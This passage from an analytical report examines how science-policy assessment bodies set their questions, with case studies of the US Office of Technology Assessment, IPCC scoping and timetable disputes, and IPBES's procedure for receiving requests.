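Cash and colleagues add that mediators should make the boundary "selectively" permeable, so that users' needs reach researchers but political pressure on the research does not. They offer this, like their other proposals for organizations, as a hypothesis suggested by their cases. Mediation does not require a separate organization. *Achieving Conservation Science that Bridges the Knowledge–Action Boundary* lists three alternatives for environmental management: placing research scientists inside the agencies that manage resources, creating formal links between those agencies and research institutions, and training professionals to work on both sides.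 *Scientific Advisory Committees at the World Health Organization* applies the concept to the WHO's own staff, who help scientists reach consensus on the evidence and then help decision-makers consider it.

### The Office of Technology Assessment

The US Congress ran an organization of this kind for about two decades. A 1972 law created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to explain the likely effects of new technologies to legislators, who otherwise depended heavily on the executive branch and lobbyists for technical information.

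Most questions came from congressional committees. A committee chair could request a study independently or on behalf of the committee's senior minority member or a majority of its members. The OTA's governing board and its director could also start studies. The board, which had six senators and six representatives divided equally between the parties, decided which studies went ahead. OTA staff then worked with the committee's staff to turn a broad request into questions researchers could answer. For each major study, the OTA recruited an advisory panel of outside experts and people with a stake in the subject, such as companies and campaign groups. Staff wrote the report, sent drafts to outside reviewers and submitted the result to the board for release. Reports usually set out policy options and what each would do, without recommending one.

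The OTA was policymaker-driven because legislators made the final decision on the topics, although its staff had considerable influence over the wording. It also fits most of Guston's account. Its reports were boundary objects that members of either party could use in a debate, and its panels brought the two sides together. The political scientist Bruce Bimber argued in *The Politics of Expertise in Congress* (1996) that the OTA had to stay neutral because it served many committees and both parties.

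Republicans won both houses in November 1994 after promising to cut spending, and Congress's own budget was an early target. Critics argued that OTA studies took too long and duplicated work other agencies could do. Some conservatives also thought the office was biased, partly because of its sceptical reports in the 1980s on President Reagan's missile defence plans. Amo Houghton, a Republican congressman, led a failed attempt to save it. The OTA closed in September 1995, after producing about 750 reports.

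The OTA's closure suggests that letting policymakers ask the questions is not enough to keep an assessment body safe. The people who could request studies, above all committee chairs, gained most from the OTA, and House chairs had been Democrats for forty years. The new Republican majority had much less reason to value a service it had rarely controlled. The OTA was accountable to both Congress and scientists, but Congress could end it by withholding about $20 million a year, whereas scientists could only protest. One closure can't show which of these causes mattered, and a Congress determined to make a visible cut might also have closed an office that worked faster or was more popular.

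### What the theory implies for setting the agenda

The literature on the three criteria deals with the whole relationship between science and policy, and only part of it concerns the choice of questions. To get from the theory to a view about agenda-setting takes an argument with several steps:

1. A report influences an audience only if that audience finds it sufficiently credible, salient and legitimate.
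2. Users who help to choose the questions make a report more salient, because they know what they have to decide and when. If a process excludes them, they are also less likely to see it as legitimate.
3. Users who influence the answers make a report less credible.
4. An organization can let users influence the questions while keeping them away from the answers.
5. Therefore a body that does this is more likely to influence its users than one whose experts choose the questions alone, or one whose governments control both the questions and the answers.

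The legitimacy criterion may be too strict if it implies that countries will resist assessments focused on other regions. Noelle Eckley Selin's chapter in the 2006 book asks why certain assessments of persistent organic pollutants (toxic chemicals that break down slowly) had such significant influence on global negotiations, although they focused on Europe and North America. Countries outside those regions either found the assessments fair enough or needed the information badly enough to overlook their regional focus.

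The next step assumes that users know what to ask, which Clark and colleagues give reasons to doubt. They contrast two pictures of how policymakers decide. In one, policymakers weigh the costs and benefits of all their options and understand their problem well enough to put clear questions to scientists, who answer them in a report. In the other, policymakers have little time, rely on rules of thumb, and work out what the problem is through repeated exchanges with scientists and other interested groups. The policymaker-driven design fits the first picture, but the project's findings fit the second better. Clark and colleagues write that decision-makers and scientists alike often misjudge which policy questions science can best help answer. If that is right, governments that send in a list of questions will get less out of an assessment than governments that draft the list with experts. Joint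 drafting also takes longer, and the Nebraska collaboration had been developing since the 1970s.

The Canadian fisheries committee supports the claim about credibility, but managers and fishermen reacted in opposite ways to the same closeness. The effect depends on whether an audience trusts the people who have the influence. Governments that trust one another could probably influence an assessment quite heavily before any of them stopped believing it. In a group that includes rivals, some governments would stop believing it after much less influence.

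Most of the disagreement between the two designs is over whether the questions can be separated from the answers. A ministry that asks what licensing AI models would cost industry, but never asks about the benefits, influences the findings even if it doesn't edit the text. Experts can limit this influence if they have the right to renegotiate or add questions. It also helps to involve stakeholders before the analysis begins. Organizers of the US National Assessment of Climate Change brought regional groups of stakeholders together at the start to help with scoping and the agenda, then left the analysis to a more selective group of experts. Cash and colleagues present this as a way to address salience and legitimacy first and credibility afterwards.

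Even if every step of the argument is correct, it does not establish which users should take part or who decides when they disagree. The OTA's board could settle such disputes by a vote among legislators from one country.

### Objections to the theory

Sarkki and colleagues object that scholars widely accept the three criteria but have paid less attention to the trade-offs among them. They identify four potential trade-offs, using evidence on bodies that link science and policy on biodiversity. Scientists who spend time with policymakers have less time for research, clear messages lose some of the complexity of the evidence, and fast answers leave less time for quality control and consensus. The fourth, the "push–pull" trade-off, bears directly on agenda-setting, because researchers who follow policy demand closely are useful now but may miss emerging problems that nobody in government has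 noticed. *CRELE Choices*, a brief for people who design or fund bodies between science and policy, uses the same categories and treats them as choices that designers have to manage. In its plans for an antimicrobial resistance panel, for example, Global Strategy Lab suggests that the policy summaries may become more relevant if governments directly control them, but that political interference could damage the panel's credibility.

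Cash and colleagues had anticipated much of this objection. They list ways in which efforts to raise one criterion can lower another, as well as cases where two rise together. Scientists from developing countries, for example, can make a northern-dominated assessment more credible by adding knowledge it lacked, more salient by asking different questions, and more legitimate by widening its ownership. Some trade-offs may also ease with time. Sarkki, Tinch and colleagues (2015), in *Adding 'iterativity' to the credibility, relevance, legitimacy*, propose iterativity as a further criterion to capture how the relationship between scientists and policymakers develops. A panel that reports every year can give a quick answer in one report and a more careful one in the next. The objection still has some force, because designers are supposed to balance the criteria, and Cash and colleagues admit that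 they have found no formula for doing so.

Measuring these criteria is a harder problem. *Conceptualizing Credibility, Relevance and Legitimacy* (2015), by Ulrich Heink and colleagues, discusses the difficulties of using them to evaluate real bodies. Part of the trouble is that researchers use the words in different senses. For Cash and colleagues, credibility is a perception. Global Strategy Lab defines it as the scientific integrity and robustness of a panel's outputs, which a report could have even if nobody believed it. Readers also sometimes trust bad science. Another difficulty is that Cash and colleagues say only that thresholds exist, wherever they lie, and that they vary between issues and over time. This makes the theory flexible enough to explain any failure afterwards, because one can always claim that the report fell below some threshold.

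Researchers could reduce the problem by measuring the judgments before the outcome is known. When a report comes out, they could ask officials in several countries whether they believe it, whether it bears on a decision they face and whether they consider the process fair, then check a year or two later which officials had used it. None of the case studies described here did this. For now, the criteria are more dependable as a checklist for designing assessments than as a way to predict which reports will succeed.

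Policymakers may not share these criteria, even though the theory is about what audiences think. Dunn and Laing (2017), in *Policy-makers perspectives on credibility, relevance and legitimacy (CRELE)*, interviewed more than seventy policymakers about their experience in the urban water sector. They concluded that the three criteria mainly reflect scientists' perspective, and proposed applicability, comprehensiveness, timing and accessibility instead.

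Some of the difference is in the labels. Cash and colleagues already count timing, scale and fit with the user's circumstances as parts of salience, so applicability and timing don't add much. Accessibility adds more, since a report can be relevant, trusted and fair and still be too technical for a busy official to use. Cash and colleagues treat this as part of translation, which is a task for the organization, not something readers judge. Legitimacy may be missing from the new list because of the setting. A city water agency that commissions research for its own use has little reason to ask whether the process was fair to others, but fairness matters to states with conflicting interests that have to negotiate from the same report. Even so, the study is a reason for anyone planning an international assessment to ask the intended readers what they need before assuming that the three criteria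 cover it.

Clark Miller objected to the theory of boundary organizations in *Hybrid Management* (2001), arguing that it grew out of conditions in the United States, where scientific and political institutions have long been stable and an organization can settle between them. World politics is more contested, because there is no world legislature and governments disagree about which institutions have authority and whose expertise counts. Miller studied the body that advises the parties to the UN climate convention on science and technology, and concluded that such organizations manage "hybrids", mixtures of scientific and political elements that nobody can cleanly separate, rather than just carrying messages between two separate worlds. For example, a country's official greenhouse gas emissions figure depends on both measurements and negotiated decisions about which gases count and which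 country is responsible for them.

Guston's account doesn't require a fixed boundary around science, since it builds on Gieryn's view that people negotiate where science ends. But this flexibility doesn't help much with accountability. The OTA could name its political principal, and the US National Academies can name a study's sponsor. An international panel answers to many governments that want different things, and scientists as a group have no body that could hold it to account on their behalf. Its designers have to decide which governments may put questions, how those governments settle disagreements and who can object for the scientists. The IPCC has had to settle these matters among its member governments.

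## How governments and scientists scope IPCC reports

The IPCC's member governments decide by consensus, so any of them can delay a report's outline or timetable. But scientists write the first draft of the outline and select the authors. Governments and scientists have produced six full assessments this way since 1990. For the seventh, governments agreed on the scope of the three main volumes within three months of the scientists' scoping meeting, but in March 2026 they were still arguing about when to publish them.

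### From the plenary to the authors

An assessment cycle begins when governments elect the Bureau, which serves until the cycle ends. In July 2023 they elected Jim Skea, a British scientist, as chair for the seventh cycle. The plenary then decides which reports to produce. Other bodies can ask for a report, but the plenary can decline.

Scientists take the lead at the scoping meeting. Governments, observer organisations and Bureau members nominate experts, and the Bureau of the responsible working group selects the participants. IPCC procedures require it to consider their expertise, range of views, region, gender and any previous work for the IPCC. It can also include people who use the reports, such as government officials. The experts for the seventh assessment met in Kuala Lumpur in December 2024 and drafted an outline for each volume, with chapter titles and bullet points on what each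 chapter might cover.

The outlines then went to a plenary in Hangzhou, China, held from 24 February to 1 March 2025. *Summary of the 62nd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change* (Bullon-Cassis, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2025) describes the process. Governments commented on each chapter, the scientists who co-chair the working groups revised the text, and governments commented again. When they could not agree on a phrase, the chair sent the countries concerned into a "huddle", an informal side discussion. Norway pointed out that under the IPCC's rules governments only "agree" outlines, whereas they "approve" summaries for policymakers. Sweden, Luxembourg and Ukraine asked the others not to negotiate line by line, but governments did so for much of the week.

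Once there is an outline, the working groups can choose their authors. The working group on limiting climate change chose 222 experts from over 1,200 nominations for the seventh assessment (Templeton, Botchwey and Davenport, 2025, *Summary of the 63rd Session of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change*). Russia complained that each working group had selected only one Russian author.

Authors must keep to the chapters in the outline but have some freedom within them. Winston Chow, who co-chairs the working group on impacts, told Saudi Arabia that the outline guides authors and is not meant to influence their findings. Authors also receive a background document from the scoping stage, which is more detailed than the outline. When governments asked for more references in the chapter on food, Chow replied that the background document already contained them. Saudi Arabia asked the working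 group on limiting emissions not to give its authors this document, arguing that it would be out of date.

| Power | Governments | Scientists |
|---|---|---|
| Granting the mandate | Decide in plenary which reports to have | The Bureau can make proposals |
| Proposing topics | Comment on the draft outline | Propose topics at the scoping meeting |
| Wording the questions | Amend chapter titles and bullet points | Write the first draft and the revisions |
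| Approving the outline | Agree it by consensus | No formal say |
| Choosing the authors | Nominate, alongside observer organisations | Select from the nominations |
| Setting the deadline | Agree the timetable by consensus | Propose the timetable |
| Approving the text | Approve the summary line by line | Write the chapters, with which the summary must be consistent |

Governments make the final decision on the outline, so the IPCC is formally policymaker-driven. In practice, both governments and scientists shape the questions, because governments react to a text that scientists wrote, and that text consists mostly of headings. Under a heading such as "Energy systems", the authors decide which questions about energy to answer. Governments have set more specific questions at least twice, for the synthesis of the Third Assessment and for the special report on 1.5 °C of warming.

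### Nine questions for the Third Assessment

The synthesis report of the Third Assessment, published in 2001, answered nine "policy-relevant scientific questions". The IPCC wanted policymakers to help frame what the report addressed, as well as review and approve what scientists had written. One question was about the potential, costs and timing of emission cuts, and another was about which findings were robust and which uncertainties mattered most.

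The IPCC's method of collecting the questions was weak. The researcher Alison Shaw reported in 2005 that the process had been fairly ad hoc and had involved only a select number of governments. A government left out has little reason to see the questions as its own, even if it later approves the answers. This problem of legitimacy would have remained even if all nine questions had been excellent.

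The format also had limits that a better process would not have removed. A synthesis report integrates the findings of the working groups' volumes, so its questions could change how that material was organized but could not lead to a review of literature the volumes had left out. Governments that want to influence what authors read have to submit their questions before the working groups start.

In the first of the nine questions, governments asked what scientific, technical and economic analysis could contribute to determining "dangerous" interference with the climate. The experts answered that the sciences can supply essential evidence, but that the decision itself is a value judgement that societies have to make through politics. This was probably the right answer, but it did not give ministers a threshold for dangerous interference.

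Later synthesis reports are organised by topic. In 2020, the plenary adopted an outline for the sixth assessment's synthesis that had sections on current trends, long-term futures and near-term responses.

### The special report on 1.5 °C

At the Paris climate conference in December 2015, governments adopted the goal of keeping warming well below 2 °C and pursuing efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Small island states had campaigned for the lower figure for years. The conference also invited the IPCC to produce a special report in 2018 on the impacts of 1.5 °C of warming and the emission pathways that would lead to it.

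The IPCC accepted in 2016 and scoped the report through its usual procedure, which left room for additions. The final title placed the subject in the context of sustainable development and efforts to eradicate poverty, neither of which was in the invitation. Governments approved the summary in October 2018, less than three years after the invitation.

The main difficulty was the lack of research on 1.5 °C. Most studies had treated 2 °C as the ambitious case, and the fifth assessment had found few studies of pathways that would bring warming back to 1.5 °C. *Taking science by surprise* (Livingston and Rummukainen, 2020) found that the request redirected research. Scientists who had not planned to study 1.5 °C took it up because the IPCC would soon need literature to assess. Modelling groups produced new scenarios, and others compared the damage at 1.5 °C and 2 °C.

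Assessors can normally only report such a gap, but the Paris conference showed that a sufficiently prominent request with a deadline can change what researchers work on. How beneficial this was depends on what they would have done instead, which is hard to find out. Modellers who worked on 1.5 °C had less time to study, for example, the consequences of 3 °C, which may be the more likely outcome.

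This was arguably the IPCC's most useful report. The request came from the body that negotiates climate policy, which had just written the 1.5 °C figure into an agreement and needed to know what it implied. The report could therefore give specific answers. For example, it concluded that the world would lose 70–90% of its warm-water coral reefs at 1.5 °C and nearly all of them at 2 °C, and that carbon dioxide emissions would have to reach net zero around 2050 to limit warming to 1.5 °C with little or no overshoot. Policymakers used these results. Within days of publication, the UK government asked its climate advisers whether the country should adopt a net-zero target, and the following year it legislated for one by 2050. At the 2021 climate conference in Glasgow, governments put the report's figure for emission cuts by 2030 into their joint decision. The UN Foundation's *Inside the IPCC*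 credits the report with permanently changing the global conversation on climate change.

The evidence for this is suggestive but not strong. Nobody can know what governments would have done after 2018 without the report, and the school strikes and heatwaves of that period also pushed them towards net-zero targets. The IPCC's early reports could also be called the most useful, because they helped to bring about the climate convention. Still, governments have written few other IPCC findings into national law so directly.

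At the climate conference in Katowice in December 2018, the United States, Saudi Arabia, Russia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the IPCC report that the conference had asked for, and the final text welcomed only its timely completion. All four governments had taken part in inviting the report and approving its summary. Asking for a report therefore seems to do little to commit a government to accepting its findings.

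The wording of the request may also have skewed the answer. Modellers who are asked how the world could stay at 1.5 °C look for ways to do it, and most of the pathways they found relied on removing large amounts of carbon dioxide from the air later in the century. Kevin Anderson and Oliver Geden had already criticised the 2 °C scenarios in the fifth assessment on these grounds, arguing that modellers kept policymakers interested by showing that policymakers' targets were still achievable. The 1.5 °C report called the required transitions "unprecedented", but readers could more easily conclude that the target was within reach than notice that it depended on technology that hardly existed at scale.

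### What governments changed in Hangzhou

The outlines for the seventh assessment cover the whole field, so governments had far more to disagree about. The plenary closed more than 30 hours late. A group discussing the finance chapter of the volume on limiting emissions met for 14 hours without agreeing on the chapter's title, and the plenary eventually settled on "Finance".

| Scientists' draft or revision | Agreed outline |
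|---|---|
| Plain-language overviews in the chapters on climate science | Deleted; authors to write clear executive summaries |
| "Abrupt changes, tipping points and high impact events" | "Abrupt changes, low-likelihood high impact events and critical thresholds, including tipping points" |
| "Losses and damages" | "Responses to losses and damages" |
| National climate pledges and long-term targets, in the chapter on future emissions | "Current policies and projections" |
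| Emissions from existing and planned long-lived infrastructure | Deleted |
| "Lock-in" of energy infrastructure | "Changes and timescales" |
| "Cost of inaction" | Costs and benefits of different options |

According to Bullon-Cassis and colleagues, Saudi Arabia, India, China and Russia pressed for most of these changes, mainly arguing that the IPCC must not prescribe policy. When New Zealand said that evaluating policies falls within science, China replied that evaluating individual countries' policies does not, because it rests on value judgements. Diana Ürge-Vorsatz, a vice-chair of the IPCC, warned that losing the ability to discuss policies for particular sectors would be "a major step backwards in our 30-year history".

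The dispute over plain-language overviews shows how a few governments can prevail when decisions require consensus. The scoping meeting had suggested the overviews because local authorities, companies and the public struggle with the jargon of climate science. Twenty countries, including China, supported the co-chairs' revised text, which included the overviews. Saudi Arabia, India, Algeria and Russia objected, and India argued that the overviews would compete with the summary for policymakers. A huddle then agreed to remove them.

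Many governments had asked for the "cost of inaction" to be included. The co-chairs added it to the volume on impacts, but Saudi Arabia and India had it taken out. Other governments also wanted deletions. Germany asked the authors to avoid terms such as "equitable", and Canada objected to a phrase about the "winners and losers" of cutting emissions. France, Chile, the Netherlands and Vanuatu opposed a reference to deep-sea mining, which was removed.

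Some government requests improved the outlines. Japan and several island states wanted the chapter on regional climate to cover tropical cyclones. The co-chairs first refused, saying this would create an imbalance with other severe weather, but agreed a day later. Governments also obtained references to ocean acidification, mental health, and the particular situation of the least developed countries. The countries most affected by these subjects are well placed to notice them.

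The deletions may matter less than the arguments over them suggested. Tipping points still appear in a chapter title, with a footnote that defines them, and authors who assess "current policies" can hardly ignore national pledges. The deletion of emissions from planned infrastructure is more serious. The sixth assessment found that existing and planned fossil fuel infrastructure would, without further abatement, emit more than pathways to 1.5 °C allow. Authors can return to this finding in the seventh assessment, but the outline no longer lists the topic, and a government that dislikes the result can point to that omission.

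Governments also overruled experts to protect the environment. The IPCC is preparing a methodology report on how countries should count carbon dioxide that they remove from the air or capture. Its scientists had proposed including a volume on removing the gas directly from seawater and other waterbodies, which they found to meet their six selection criteria. France, Germany, Belgium and others feared that this would encourage a technology with unknown effects on marine life. Saudi Arabia, which had pressed for many deletions in Hangzhou, defended the scientists' draft and wanted the IPCC to cover every technology that experts recognised. At the next plenary, in Lima in October 2025, governments dropped the volume and agreed to hold an expert meeting instead, as Templeton and colleagues report.

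Scientists can also get around a refusal by the plenary. In Hangzhou, the plenary postponed a proposed expert meeting on tipping points. The working group on climate science then planned a narrower meeting with the World Climate Research Programme, an outside research body, at no cost to the IPCC. In Lima, India and South Korea complained that nobody had told them about it.

### The dispute over the timetable

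The governments agreed on the outlines in Hangzhou but not on the dates, which they had also failed to settle in January and July 2024. The working groups proposed to finish their volumes in May, June and July 2028, in time for the second global stocktake, the review of collective progress that countries carry out every five years under the Paris Agreement.

Most governments, including the European countries and many small island states, supported publishing the volumes before the stocktake. Small island states have few climate scientists of their own, and Australia pointed out that such countries depend on the IPCC to take part in international negotiations. If the volumes came out later, negotiators would have to rely on the sixth assessment.

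India, Saudi Arabia, China, Russia, South Africa and Kenya were among those who wanted more time. In Hangzhou, India proposed publishing the volumes between July 2028 and April 2029. These governments said that overlapping reviews would overwhelm ministries with few staff and that scientists in developing countries needed longer to publish. Kenya called a realistic timeline "a great equalizer". India also said that the stocktake is external to the IPCC and that no rule obliges the Panel to meet the stocktake's deadlines.

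Both sides appealed to inclusiveness. A slower timetable helps a ministry that has two people to read thousands of pages, but it also asks volunteer authors to commit for longer, and Joy Pereira, a co-chair from Malaysia, warned that some would lose interest. Neither argument is obviously wrong. Many of the smallest delegations, which overlapping reviews should hurt most, opposed the slower timetable, and this weakens the case for it. But several African governments with real capacity problems supported it, so it would be unfair to treat all its supporters as trying to delay inconvenient findings.

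In Lima, the co-chairs proposed a compromise with longer review periods and two-month gaps between approval sessions. Chile, Malaysia, New Zealand and many small island states accepted it, but India and Saudi Arabia insisted on completion in 2029. The plenary approved only the work planned for 2026. According to Templeton and colleagues, a dispute of this kind is unprecedented at the IPCC, and governments had agreed on the workplans for the previous two cycles with little difficulty.

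Skea left the timetable off the provisional agenda for the following session, in Bangkok in March 2026, because he saw no sign that governments were ready to change their positions. Several governments objected and it was restored, but by then some delegations had stayed at home or come without a mandate to negotiate, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *64th Session of the IPCC (IPCC-64)* (2026). *IPCC’s AR7 timeline impasse persists over ‘science’ versus ‘politics’ divide* (Bomzan, 2026) attributes the deadlock to the link with the stocktake. The session ended without a formal decision, according to the IPCC, and governments deferred the matter to their 65th session. They had also planned to approve the next budget there, so another failure could delay funding as well as the timetable. Meanwhile, the report authors had held their first joint meeting in December 2025 and were working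 to the co-chairs' proposed schedule.

### The position of the United States

The United States did not attend the Hangzhou session, the first IPCC session it had ever missed. Governments therefore agreed on the outlines for the seventh assessment without a country that employs a large share of the world's climate scientists and that had objected to the "burning embers" diagram a generation earlier.

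In January 2026 the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC and IPBES. The legal effect of leaving the IPCC is unclear because the IPCC has no treaty. Countries belong to it through their membership of the World Meteorological Organization or the United Nations, so leaving mostly means not taking part and not contributing money. A later administration could presumably return by sending a delegation. In March 2026 the Earth Negotiations Bulletin still listed 195 IPCC members.

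Table.Media's *IPCC* (2026) reported that the US withdrawal had put the budget under significant pressure. In Lima, before the withdrawal, governments had noted an accelerating decline in voluntary contributions, and the secretariat reported a shortfall of 1.7 million Swiss francs for 2025. In Bangkok, the head of the UN Environment Programme warned that the fund would soon run out if spending continued to exceed income.

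American scientists can still take part, since observer organisations may nominate authors. In 2025 a group of US universities put forward American candidates when their government did not. Katherine Calvin, an American, was still co-chairing the working group on limiting emissions in October 2025. Because the IPCC divides powers between governments and scientists, a government that leaves gives up its say over the outline and the summary but cannot withdraw its country's researchers.

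### The price of consensus

Shared scoping makes it harder for governments to claim later that scientists imposed the agenda, because governments from every region argued over the outlines in detail, added subjects that mattered to them and then accepted the result. However, the reaction to the 1.5 °C report in Katowice suggests that shared scoping may not stop governments from disputing the findings.

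The drawbacks come mainly from the consensus rule. The authors cannot start until governments agree on an outline, so the governments that want the report soonest are under the most pressure to give way. This probably explains why four countries could defeat twenty over the plain-language overviews. Objectors do not always win. Saudi Arabia failed to remove "and their causes" from the titles of two chapters on changes in the climate, and Saudi Arabia and China failed to remove a whole chapter on links between sectors. But every contested phrase takes time, and a government that is in no hurry loses little by contesting it.

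Long sessions are also hardest on small delegations. Of the 195 members, only 89 came to Lima, 106 to Bangkok and 124 to Hangzhou. Most delegates from developing countries left Hangzhou before the final decisions. Panama's delegate said as she left that she had expected to work on "a scientific, not a political report". By the last evening Australia was the only country from the South-West Pacific still in the room, and it relayed requests from Vanuatu and Palau. Although the procedure formally gives every government an equal say, those that could stay had more influence.

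In e-mc2.gr's *Global Climate Panel Faces Strife, Potential Funding Crunch*, Mike Hulme, a Cambridge researcher who has studied the IPCC for years, suggests that the tacit assumptions that held the panel together may be fraying. The dispute over the timetable supports this view. In earlier cycles, governments generally left the dates to the scientists, as Antigua and Barbuda reminded the others in Lima. No written rule required this, so nothing prevented a minority of governments from contesting them.

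A new body could avoid this trouble by fixing its reporting dates in its founding rules. The Montreal Protocol does this for its panels, so its member governments can argue about the questions without also arguing about when reports are due.

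## How IPBES turns requests into assessments

IPBES starts drafting from questions that governments and others send in, whereas governments at the IPCC mostly react to an outline that scientists have drafted. IPBES has called for questions four times, in 2013, 2018, 2022 and 2025, which makes it the closest existing example of a standing invitation. Experts merge and rank the requests before the plenary sees them, and in 2018 only about one member government in ten sent any. The description of the current work programme as "entirely demand-driven" in CORDIS, the European Commission's database of research projects, is therefore too strong.

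### From request to outline

IPBES's *Procedure for receiving and prioritizing requests put to the Platform* (2013), which the plenary adopted at its first session, lets governments and biodiversity treaties send "requests". UN bodies, scientific organisations, campaign groups, Indigenous peoples and companies can send "inputs and suggestions", which IPBES takes into account as appropriate. IPBES encourages joint submissions and encourages governments to send their requests through the treaties.

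Anyone submitting a request must provide information on ten points, which IPBES later uses to rank the submissions. They include how urgent the issue is, which policy or process the work would serve, what others have already done, whether enough literature and expertise exist, who would benefit, and what the work would cost. The point about literature guards against questions that nobody has studied. In the 2022 call, the UK asked for an assessment of gender and biodiversity and suggested that IPBES first invite researchers to build up the evidence.

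Submissions should arrive at least six months before a plenary, and the secretariat publishes them. The Multidisciplinary Expert Panel and the Bureau, ten people whom the plenary elects to oversee administration, then jointly rank them. Their report should be ready 12 weeks before the plenary, with a prioritised list and an estimate of the resources required. The procedure does not bind the plenary, which can choose something else.

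For a favored topic, the Expert Panel and Bureau write an initial scoping report on the assessment's purpose and feasibility. In 2023, for example, they put IPBES's *Initial scoping report for a second global assessment* (2023) to the plenary, which agreed to start full scoping. The plenary approved the resulting five-chapter outline in December 2024, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 9–16 December 2024* (2024). "Fast-track" assessments can skip a stage, and governments approved two outright at the 2023 session. Authors then write the chapters, outsiders review them, and governments approve the summary line by line, as at the IPCC.

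### Five themes from the 2018 call

On 11 July 2018, IPBES asked for priorities up to 2030, with a deadline of 30 September. Its *Report on the prioritization of requests, inputs and suggestions* (2019) records requests from 13 governments, five treaties and the EU, which has extra rights as an observer. UN bodies and other organisations sent 22 submissions. Holders of Indigenous and local knowledge, and experts on it, sent two.

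The Expert Panel and Bureau met in Bonn on 22–26 October 2018. Many submissions overlapped, so they sorted most of them into five broad themes and judged the themes against the ten criteria, with special attention to urgency and policy relevance. They gave extra attention to the treaties' requests because many governments had sent nothing. They chose three themes and left the other two for the next call, to keep the work programme flexible. When planning the assessments, they took account of an internal review's advice to run no more than three at once and bring no more than two to any plenary.

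| Theme | Who asked, among others | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Biodiversity and the Sustainable Development Goals | Convention on Biological Diversity (CBD), EU, China, France, Norway | Assessment of biodiversity, water, food and health, approved December 2024 |
| Underlying causes of biodiversity loss | CBD, EU, Norway, UK | Transformative change assessment, approved December 2024 |
| Business and biodiversity | CBD, EU, Japan, Norway, Mexico | Business assessment, approved February 2026 |
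| Ecological connectivity | Convention on Migratory Species (CMS), desertification convention, Colombia, France | Deferred; assessment with spatial planning due in 2027 |
| State of biodiversity and trends | CBD, EU, Japan, Norway, UK | Deferred; second global assessment due in 2028 |

All five themes eventually led to an assessment, but narrow questions did less well. CITES, the treaty on trade in wild species, had asked about the conservation status of its listed traded species in each country. The wetlands convention had asked about peatlands, and a group of vulture specialists had asked about scavengers. The Expert Panel and Bureau put all three requests under the fifth theme, as possible subjects for separate assessments or as parts of a global one. An official deciding whether to allow exports of a particular animal will probably not find the answer in a chapter on global trends. Parties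 to the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, can ask their technology panel about a single use of a single chemical.

In its most recent call, IPBES (2025) told stakeholders that its Expert Panel and Bureau often summarise or merge submissions. This can lose the point of a question. China asked in 2013 about the links between conservation and poverty, and IPBES's *Supporting documentation on the prioritization of requests, inputs and suggestions* (2013) placed the request in a bundle on human well-being, for the regional and global assessments to cover. China asked about poverty again in 2018, and the request went into the theme on the Sustainable Development Goals, from which IPBES selected water, food and health. Poverty reappeared as a priority after the 2025 call but still has no assessment of its own.

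The criteria are public but unweighted. In their 2019 report, the Expert Panel and Bureau explained each choice in a paragraph without giving scores, so a government whose topic was not chosen could read the reasons but could not check the ranking.

### The business assessment from request to publication

The business assessment took more than seven years. France had made a similar request in 2013, when it asked IPBES to develop tools for measuring a product's effects on biodiversity over its whole life cycle and said companies were asking for them. IPBES noted that it has no mandate to develop tools and can only assess them, encourage research and provide access.

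In 2018 the CBD, with support from Japan, Norway and the EU, asked for an assessment of how productive sectors such as farming affect biodiversity, and of the criteria and indicators for measuring those effects. The aim was to help companies reduce the damage and report on it consistently. The UN Environment Programme suggested looking at how much particular sectors depend on nature. The Expert Panel and Bureau combined the two proposals but limited the assessment to measurement, since earlier assessments had already covered the general value of biodiversity to these sectors. They proposed a two-year fast-track assessment to begin in 2021, and the plenary adopted it as part of the work programme in May 2019.

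The pandemic then delayed the plenary session that the Expert Panel and Bureau had expected in 2021 until July 2022, when governments approved the scoping report. In May 2025, officials from member countries discussed the draft summary with IPBES during an additional government review. The authors had to respond to more than 6,000 comments in all. Governments approved the summary in Manchester on 8 February 2026, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 2–9 February 2026* (2026).

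The delay made the report somewhat less relevant to policy. The CBD's parties adopted the Kunming-Montreal Global Biodiversity Framework in December 2022, more than three years before the report came out. One of the framework's targets is to get large companies to assess and disclose their effects on biodiversity, and negotiators had to settle that target without the assessment the CBD had requested. Governments still writing disclosure rules can use the report's guidance on choosing between methods by their coverage, accuracy and responsiveness to change.

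The scoping report was useful in the final negotiation. Some delegates in Manchester wanted to add text on sharing the benefits of genetic resources. According to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Daily report for 5 February 2026* (2026), the authors replied that some of the proposed text went beyond the scope of the assessment, and several delegations agreed. Authors can resist a late addition more easily when governments themselves have approved the limits.

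### Who sends the requests

IPBES had about 130 members in 2018. The 13 governments that sent requests were Belgium, Brazil, China, Colombia, Finland, France, Japan, Mexico, New Zealand, Norway, South Africa, the UK and the United States. One of them was African, and none represented a least developed country or small island state.

The next call, in September 2022, drew fewer responses. IPBES's 2023 report on the prioritization of requests counts ten governments, the EU and one treaty body, plus nine suggestions from other organisations. According to the submissions IPBES published, the ten governments were Bolivia, France, Spain, the UK, the United States and the five Nordic countries, which sent one request together. The UK made five requests, the United States four and Bolivia one. In 2018 the Expert Panel and Bureau considered the number of requests per theme as well as the criteria,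 so a ministry with enough staff to write five requests may have more influence than a ministry that can write only one.

Limited capacity is at least part of the explanation, and lack of interest may be another. Each member government has a "national focal point", an official whose tasks include sending in requests, nominating experts and coordinating comments on drafts. *Midterm review under the rolling work programme up to 2030* (Stott, Tshidada and colleagues, 2025) found that some focal points have the support of a national platform while others lack the resources to engage fully.

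The treaties partly make up for this. The CBD has 196 parties, so nearly every government can influence its requests without writing to IPBES. According to CBD documents, its scientific advisory body draws up a list, which the parties then adopt. The CBD's *Programme of work of the Intergovernmental Science-Policy Platform* records that in December 2022 the parties invited IPBES to consider the requests annexed to their decision. This broad participation probably explains why the Expert Panel and Bureau gave the treaties so much attention in 2018. Relying on the treaties also concentrates influence in the CBD, which had made requests under four of the five themes. The United States, which has never joined the CBD, could only write to IPBES directly.

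Smaller treaty bodies have to keep pressing their requests. In 2018, the Convention on Migratory Species (CMS) asked IPBES to assess ecological connectivity, meaning whether animals and natural processes can still move between habitats. After IPBES postponed the assessment, the convention instructed its secretariat to press for its inclusion at the 2022 plenary, according to CMS documents. Spain, the UK and the United States asked for similar work in the next call for requests. In 2023, the plenary approved a fast-track assessment covering both connectivity and the planning of land and sea use. It should be finished in 2027, nine years after the first request.

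### What reviewers found about policy use

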